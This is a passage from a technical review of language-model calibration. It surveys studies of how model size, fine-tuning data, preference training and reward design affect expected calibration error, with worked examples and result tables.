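| Sentiment | 25,000 | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Inference between sentences | 392,702 | Mixed speech and writing | Image captions | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Commonsense reasoning | 73,546 | Sentence continuations | Harder continuations | Lower | Lower |

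These are general tendencies across the five models. Minderer and colleagues found much the same pattern in most families of image classifiers.

In the commonsense task, the model chooses the most reasonable of four continuations of a sentence. Xiao and colleagues call the larger models significantly better calibrated on this task, and suggest that these models are more aware of their uncertainty when they reason. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The larger models may also have gained more accuracy on this task than on the others, which would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy even if their uncertainty estimates were no better.

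Size was not the only factor. On familiar data, the base version of BERT had higher ECE than the base versions of the other four models, which are about as large. BERT was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text and the others on between 85 and 161, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that more pretraining text may improve calibration. The models also differ in their pretraining tasks, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the amount of text. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the larger version of a model if the budget allows, because it makes fewer errors on all the data and has lower ECE when the data shift.

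### When accuracy stops rising

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that whether ECE rises or falls with model size on a task depends on whether the larger model still has accuracy to gain. They fine-tuned T5 at four sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and RoBERTa at six, on four classification tasks.

Larger T5 models had lower ECE on film-review sentiment and MNLI, where they were substantially more accurate than smaller ones. On Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, and ECE increased with size for both T5 and RoBERTa.

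Some invented figures show how this works for a model that is overconfident throughout, so that its ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, small model | 60% | 72% | 0.12 |
| Hard task, large model | 75% | 82% | 0.07 |
| Easy task, small model | 91% | 94% | 0.03 |
| Easy task, large model | 92% | 98% | 0.06 |

If ECE equals confidence minus accuracy, it rises by definition whenever confidence rises faster than accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, whether they enlarged the model or trained it for longer.

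However, ECE can rise with model size even when accuracy improves. On film-review sentiment, Dan and Roth's Base model was 11 percentage points more accurate than Tiny but had a higher ECE (0.081 against 0.045). For T5, ECE fell with size on sentences from the same collection of reviews. Knowing whether accuracy has levelled off is therefore not enough to predict whether a new model's ECE will rise or fall with size.

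Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for larger models' lower ECE on BIG-Bench, where accuracy was far from its ceiling. It does not explain why Pythia's ECE on MMLU fell with size while accuracy hardly changed, but the Pythia models were base models that had not trained on any MMLU questions. Confidence seems to grow steadily with size only in models that have trained on the task.

The paper's other criticism is that larger models are more confident in their wrong answers. T5's base version, for example, got 86.5% of MNLI right with an average confidence of 94.9%, and averaged 84% confidence on the questions it got wrong. The gap of about 8 points between accuracy and average confidence is a calibration failure, but high confidence in wrong answers does not by itself show miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 also gives 0.9 to the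 tenth that are wrong. A less accurate calibrated model that always gives 0.6 looks better on this measure. If a larger model is more accurate, its confidence in its remaining errors can therefore rise even when its calibration is perfect.

Chen and colleagues also doubt the encouraging results from 2020. They attribute the low ECE on familiar data to high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence. The overconfidence shows on harder questions. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool such models, the same T5 model got 31.3% right with an average confidence of 85.6%, for an ECE of 0.54.

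### A multilingual study whose text and tables disagree

*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) states that the 2017 pattern does not hold for pretrained multilingual models, and that their calibration improves with size. The paper's tables support this for one model family and contradict it for another.

The models were fine-tuned on about 88,000 English questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and then tested in up to twelve languages. XLM-R marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, while mT5 writes the answer out. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

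| Model | Test | Exact match | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | XQuAD | 54.9% | 0.124 |
| XLM-R Large | XQuAD | 56.0% | 0.216 |
| XLM-R Base | TyDiQA | 50.0% | 0.148 |
| XLM-R Large | TyDiQA | 56.9% | 0.203 |
| XLM-R Base | MLQA | 39.0% | 0.250 |
| XLM-R Large | MLQA | 43.9% | 0.269 |
| mT5 Small | MLQA | 28.9% | 0.338 |
| mT5 Base | MLQA | 41.8% | 0.297 |
| mT5 Large | MLQA | 45.7% | 0.274 |

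XLM-R Large had higher ECE than Base on all three tests, by as much as 0.092. On MLQA, mT5's ECE fell at each step from 300 million to 580 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but mT5 Large was still no better calibrated than either version of XLM-R.

XLM-R's result on XQuAD looks like the levelling-off that Chen and colleagues describe, since accuracy rose by only 1 point. But on TyDiQA, accuracy rose by 7 points and ECE still went up. The mT5 figures fit their account better, because the step with the largest gain in accuracy also had the largest fall in ECE.

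Yang and colleagues cite Dan and Roth to support their claim, but Dan and Roth found lower ECE in larger models only on shifted data. Most of the multilingual tests count as shifted because the models were fine-tuned on English questions and tested mostly in other languages. That makes XLM-R an exception to the pattern in both earlier studies. The reason is unclear. XLM-R and mT5 differ in design and in how they produce answers, and Yang and colleagues had to calculate the models' confidence differently. They added the raw scores for the start and end positions for XLM-R and multiplied token probabilities for mT5, then rescaled both results over the 20 most likely answers.

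The exact-match rule may also affect the ECE values. If a model answers "in 1912" and the reference answer is "1912", the study counts this sensible answer as wrong and the model's high confidence in it as overconfidence.

### Questions the model can already answer

Newer models start fine-tuning with far more knowledge than BERT had. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that this knowledge can worsen calibration. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 each training question several times and sorted the questions into those it could already answer (known) and those it couldn't (unknown). They then built six equal-sized training sets from a collection of school science questions, with the share of known questions ranging from 0% to 100%.

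Calibration tended to be worse after training on sets with more known questions, both on the same kind of question and on two other tests. It got somewhat worse even when only one question in five was known. With only known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept climbing until it averaged above 85% on both right and wrong answers. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for training on only known questions.

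The explanation is similar to the one for the ResNets. Training a model on questions it can already answer only makes it more confident. It keeps making mistakes for longer on questions it can't yet answer, and those mistakes limit its confidence. But the known questions are probably also easier, and the experiment does not separate the effect of prior knowledge from the effect of difficulty.

This suggests that size could also raise ECE because a larger model already knows the answers to a larger share of the same few thousand examples. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models learn more, but they did not test this by comparing sizes within a family. Their four models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, came from different families or generations, and were all already assistants before the fine-tuning.

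Their results for ordinary fine-tuning show how far overconfidence can go when the training set really is small.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 22.0% | 0.205 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 0.165 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5% | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 0.112 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 0.095 |

ECE is close to the error rate in every row, as happens when a model is almost certain of every prediction. If nearly all of the ECE comes from overconfidence, average confidence was between 96% and 99.6%. Carrell and colleagues described ECE equal to the error rate as the limit for image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and an 8-billion-parameter language model came close to it.

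Leaving out the known questions does not reliably lower ECE. Removing a quarter of them lowered it on ARC-Challenge but raised it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues got better results by keeping all the questions and penalizing high confidence only on the known ones. With label smoothing as the penalty, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 to 0.025, compared with 0.099 for temperature scaling.

### Separating size from the rest of the training

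A larger model may have higher ECE because of its size, or because the same training recipe fits it more closely to the training examples. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how each part of the recipe affects ECE at a fixed model size.

The length of training has the clearest effect. Chen and colleagues tracked the base versions of T5 and RoBERTa during fine-tuning and found that ECE fluctuated at first, then rose once accuracy had levelled off. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned newer models for ten passes and evaluated twelve kinds of confidence score after each pass. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks good answers above bad ones and is therefore closer to AUROC than to ECE. A single extra pass could lower this ratio by as much as 0.29, and the best confidence score could change with the number of passes.

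Most of the comparisons by size did not fix the number of passes over the training data. Dan and Roth chose between two and four according to accuracy on held-out data, and Xiao and colleagues stopped early when further training did not help. If large models reach their best accuracy sooner, they will have had less training than the small ones, and the measured difference in ECE will be smaller than if both had trained equally long. A rule that let the larger models train longer would instead overstate the difference.

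The evidence on how the amount of data affects ECE is less consistent. The two WinoGrande rows above are a nearly controlled comparison. With the same task and model but about four times as many examples, ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.148. Chen and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to 1,024 per label, or 8,192 on MNLI, and found that ECE rose and fell depending on whether accuracy or confidence was growing faster. *Confident in a Confidence Score* also found significant differences between 100 and 2,000 examples with the number of passes fixed.

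Chen and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters while keeping the model the same size. Widening adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, raised confidence and ECE but not accuracy. Adding more soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed in front of the input, raised accuracy and confidence at nearly the same rate, and ECE fell. Soft prompts are much less able than adapters to fit the training data, so both results are consistent with the idea that extra capacity worsens calibration only once the model can already do the task.

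Low-rank fine-tuning, a common method for current models, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The Llama 3 results in the table, including those on WinoGrande, come from this method, so severe overconfidence can occur without changing every parameter. Wang and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the same model and found that their confidence penalty helped there too, but they were testing the penalty, so this result does not show which fine-tuning method gives lower ECE at a given size.

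None of these experiments varies model size together with the number of passes, the data or the model's prior knowledge. The comparisons by size stop at 3 billion parameters, and the newer experiments on the other factors do not compare several sizes of one current family. A better test would be to fine-tune several sizes of one current family on the same examples, record training accuracy and ECE after every pass, and compare the sizes both at equal training accuracy and after equal numbers of passes. If the larger models had higher ECE only after equal numbers of passes, the likely cause would be their closer fit to the training data, and stopping training earlier might be enough to prevent the higher ECE.

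## How post-training distorts confidence

Turning a base model into an assistant usually makes it overconfident. Post-training often replaces log loss with a reward, and the usual rewards do not depend on how much probability the model gave to its output. The resulting overconfidence appears in chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the experiments on small datasets, by contrast, log loss was the objective throughout, and models became overconfident by fitting the same labelled examples too closely.

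### Why a reward for being right favours certainty

Suppose every question in a set has two plausible answers, X and Y. X is right on 70% of the questions and Y on 30%, and nothing in a question shows which case it is. A model answers X with probability $q$ and Y otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

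which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. Log loss behaves differently.

| Probability of answering X | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | infinite |

Suppose a model faces a set of questions for which the answer X is correct 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives X a probability of 0.7, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model always answers X. The model is then right 70% of the time with a confidence of 1, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. The reward therefore pushes even a perfectly calibrated model away from calibration.

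Developers often limit this by penalizing a model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of X by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. A model that starts by giving X a probability of 0.7 ends at 0.86 with $\beta = 0.4$ and at 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty reduces the overconfidence but cannot remove it, because the multiplier is always above 1.

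Preference training uses pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked one as better. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame the overconfidence of assistants on preference collapse, which they write as

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

$\pi$ is the model's probability for a response to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. If 70% of people prefer one reply, a collapsed model might give it 95% of the pair's combined probability. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that the effect extends to multiple-choice tests, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter even when that letter is wrong.

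The benchmarks developers try to do well on can make this worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the finding that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. The paper also names the conversational format as a cause, because instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

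### Base models and their chat versions

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter on a subset of MMLU against how often that letter was right. The base model's probabilities closely matched these frequencies, but post-training raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.007 to 0.074, though the comparison covers only one model. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so a model can become more accurate on one test and worse calibrated on another.

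*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over seven tasks, every chat model had higher ECE than its base model. Putting five solved examples in the prompt sharply lowered the base models' ECE but made little difference to the chat models.

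These examples help base models mainly by showing them the format. He and colleagues measure confidence as a letter's share of the probability over all possible next tokens, which is a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{letter} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{letter} \mid \text{question, format}) \times p(\text{format} \mid \text{question}).$$

Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of starting its reply with an answer letter, and chooses B 80% of the time when it does. Its measured confidence in B is then only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Adding solved examples to the prompt can bring the chance of starting with a letter close to 1, which raises the measured confidence to about 0.8. Without examples, base models can look so underconfident that their chat versions have lower ECE on some tasks. Chat models usually start with a letter even without examples, but they are overconfident about which letter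 is correct.

To separate the two factors, He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on a trivial task, picking the option that contains a given word. When training changed only the format of the reply, ECE on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model given solved examples. When training changed the choice of letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU, although the task taught it nothing about the exam subjects. The model was most overconfident when they trained the choice with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without building a separate reward model.

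DPO also caused most of the miscalibration in a real assistant. When He and colleagues followed Mistral 7B as its developers turned it into Zephyr, they found that its confidence on MMLU stayed the same during instruction tuning but rose sharply during DPO. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested models from the same lineage on open-ended questions and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning still minimizes log loss and DPO does not. In a similar assistant built from Llama 7B, however, confidence also rose during instruction tuning.

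*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared the objectives more directly by training copies of one model on the same data with log loss, reinforcement learning or DPO. The model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Log loss restored calibration. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

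### Instruction tuning in many languages

Training with log loss does not always preserve calibration either. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on general instruction data, then tested them on exam questions in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX, up to ten options) and 42 languages (GlobalMMLU, four options).

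| Model and tuning data | MMLU-ProX ECE, base | MMLU-ProX ECE, tuned | GlobalMMLU ECE, base | GlobalMMLU ECE, tuned | GlobalMMLU ECE, tuned with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
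| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

On GlobalMMLU, tuning raised ECE for every model while adding only 1 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. ECE also rose in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. The theory predicts calibration only for questions that resemble the training data, and exam questions in Yoruba are very different from instructions in widely spoken languages.

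Mistral is an exception on MMLU-ProX, where its ECE fell slightly. Its accuracy there rose from 23.8% to 27.5% with one dataset and to 31.2% with the other, which would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Label smoothing removed most of the increase in ECE on GlobalMMLU, and for Gemma it brought ECE slightly below the base model's. It changed the tuning and required no data in the affected languages.

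### Whether the damage depends on size

The Llama comparison provides the clearest evidence because it covers several sizes of the same families. As the models grew, the accuracy gap between the base and chat versions shrank or even reversed, but He and colleagues found that the chat versions still had significantly higher ECE.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of assistants, using accuracy as a proxy for scale. In settings where models were mostly overconfident, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that an overconfident model's calibration error cannot be much higher than its share of wrong answers.

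The multilingual results are weak evidence that small models are harmed most. Tuning on OpenHermes added 0.266 to the ECE of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on GlobalMMLU and only 0.012 to that of Mistral 7B, but the three models tested come from different families, and Llama 3.1 8B was affected more than the slightly smaller Mistral. Overall, the evidence suggests that the damage neither disappears nor clearly grows with size. The comparisons stop at 72 billion parameters and include none of the leading assistants of 2026, so this may not hold for them.

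### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Temperature scaling can reduce an assistant's overconfidence, but the right temperature varies by subject. He et al. applied a fixed temperature of 2.5, proposed by Kadavath et al., to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.077 on professional law but rose from 0.055 to 0.157 on high-school psychology, where the model had been fairly well calibrated.

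Xiao, Hou and colleagues fine-tune the assistant instead. They first ask when this can work without making the model less accurate, and define a critical accuracy:

$$\text{ACC}^* = \max_{\pi}\; \text{ACC}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ECE}(\pi) = 0.$$

This is the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach with current designs and training methods. A model below it is in the calibratable regime, where it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. For a well-trained model in this regime,

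$$0 \le \text{ECE} \le 2\,(\text{ACC}^* - \text{ACC}).$$

If the critical accuracy were 60%, such a model with 50% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.20. A model above the critical accuracy is in the non-calibratable regime, where its ECE must be greater than 0 and lowering that error may reduce accuracy.

Using a model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer always brings ECE to 0, so the critical accuracy cannot limit every kind of correction. The non-calibratable regime is better understood as describing what a particular kind of training can achieve. Xiao, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to calculate the threshold for a given network.

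For models in the calibratable regime, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) minimizes the log loss of the correct letter, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, on a set of exam questions. A regularized version (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the question's own tokens $x_t$, and adds a calibration penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) - \sum_{t \ge 2} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECE}}.$$

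To compute the penalty, the method sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. It then penalizes the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a target whose largest entry is that accuracy. If answers given with about 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, the target's largest entry is 0.70. The bins and targets change during training.

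Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained four assistants on 3,000 questions from three datasets and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources.

| Assistant | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
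| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly raised their accuracy. Their general responses did about as well as before when GPT-4 judged them, so CFT did not undo the preference training. On a separate science test, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CFT for Vicuna and about the same for Llama.

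RCFT's large gains in accuracy may depend on something specific to the three training datasets, such as similar questions in the training and test sets. On the separate science test, RCFT was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than CFT for any model.

CFT uses the same log loss that produced severe overconfidence when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on small datasets. The results may differ because these assistants started out very overconfident and because CFT raised their accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that they did not fit the new questions closely. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show whether CFT works better or worse in larger models.

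### A reward that pays for accurate confidence

Another approach is to change the reward itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model reason about a question, answer it and then state a confidence $q$. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

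$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The options in the earlier example compare as follows.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
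|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the term for correctness, the model could get the best possible score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. That would earn 0, while X with a confidence of 0.7 would earn −0.21. Replacing the Brier score with log loss causes a similar problem, even with the term for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than an obviously wrong one would earn. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this because it is bounded, so the reward for correctness can always outweigh it.

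The reward makes only the stated confidence accurate. The best policy is still to answer X every time, so the probability the model assigns to X can remain close to 1.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with an ordinary reward for correctness and with the Brier term. In one experiment they trained on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and in another on mathematics problems. They then tested the models on the same kind of task and on others. All the ECE figures are for stated confidence.

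| Training task and model | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
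| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The ordinary reward lowered ECE on the training task, HotpotQA, because the model made fewer mistakes, so the drop does not contradict the claim that this reward harms calibration. The model's ECE of 0.37 equaled its error rate, as it would if the model gave every answer 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On other tasks, where accuracy improved less, ECE rose.

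The Brier term greatly reduced ECE with little or no loss of accuracy on the training task. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty also helped, but much less. On HotpotQA, the model trained on the ordinary reward had an ECE of 0.34 even with this analysis, while the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 without it. On unfamiliar tasks, the Brier-trained model's ECE was still high, at above 0.20, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

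*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper, also changes the reward, but it found more mixed effects from standard reinforcement learning. It tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after this training. When the model answered directly, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 on commonsense questions but rose from 0.861 to 0.884 on school mathematics. One version of the calibrated reward lowered ECE to 0.046 on the commonsense questions, but only to 0.803 on mathematics, where the model answered about a tenth of the problems correctly.

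### Reasoning models and stated confidence

Reasoning models, usually trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary assistants built from the same base models, on factual questions and harder reasoning tests. The reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, although the results for the ordinary reward might suggest that such models would be especially overconfident.

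The table gives some of the results on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA. The ordinary assistant's figure comes before the reasoning model's.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
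| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

Higher accuracy cannot explain these differences, since all three reasoning models were less accurate on NonambigQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the models considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. When they edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to keep only the steps that led directly to its answer, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the model's explicit assessment of its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Ordinary assistants also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer did not reliably improve calibration.

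Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), as described by Damani and colleagues, found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so when they reason more deeply, although examining their own reasoning can improve their calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers and found that assistants that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition-level problems.

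These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with ordinary assistants, which are already overconfident, while Damani and colleagues compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary assistant and still be badly calibrated. The reasoning models Yoon and colleagues tested rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which explains much of their high ECE on the harder factual questions.

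Size may also matter, since Damani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model. When Yoon and colleagues repeated their comparison at several sizes, the advantage of reasoning models over ordinary assistants grew with size. A wider gap does not establish that larger reasoning models have lower ECE than smaller ones.

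## How accuracy changes ECE when models of different size are compared

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, and that alone can lower their ECE. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and its accuracy $a$ is below $q$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a.$$

If confidence $q$ stays at 0.9, raising accuracy $a$ from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts ECE from 0.3 to 0.1. The Brier score also improves, from 0.33 to 0.17. For an underconfident model, higher accuracy raises ECE, because ECE is then $a - q$. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.98 at the same confidence of 0.9, ECE rises from 0 to 0.08.

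Real models vary their confidence from answer to answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove a more general version for models that are equally confident when they are right and equally confident when they are wrong, but differ in how often they are right. If the models are overconfident in every bin,

$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ is average confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ is average confidence on wrong ones. With $\mu_1 = 0.9$ and $\mu_0 = 0.8$, ECE is 0.26 at 60% accuracy and 0.08 at 80%.

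If two models are overconfident at every confidence level, the difference in their ECE equals the difference in average confidence minus the difference in accuracy. The 110-layer ResNet was 17 percentage points more accurate than LeNet but had a higher ECE because its average confidence was roughly 30 points higher. Pythia's accuracy on MMLU hardly changed with size, so accuracy cannot explain the fall in its ECE. In most other comparisons of base models, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, accuracy rose with size, and this alone may account for some of the fall in ECE.

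### Small models that all state high confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven assistants with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
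|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
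| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

ECE fell with almost every increase in size, even though the larger models were no less confident. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that ECE fell because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high in the smallest models.

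If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the three Gemma models on ARC, this gives 94%, 95% and 96%, while accuracy rose by 64 points. For the Llama models, average confidence rose from 81% to 92%, which offset part of the reduction in ECE from higher accuracy. Higher confidence also explains the one exception in the table. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was more accurate on ARC than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but its average confidence was about 98%, compared with about 88%.

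A lower ECE did not always mean more informative confidence. Gemma's ECE on ARC fell from 0.224 at 4 billion parameters to 0.068 at 12 billion, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.544 to 0.509, which is barely better than chance. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.522 for the smallest model to 0.655 for the largest.

Anything that distorts measured accuracy also distorts ECE. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option always came first. A model that always chose the first option with 90% confidence would have had 100% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10. After Shen shuffled the options, the same model would have had 24.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.65.

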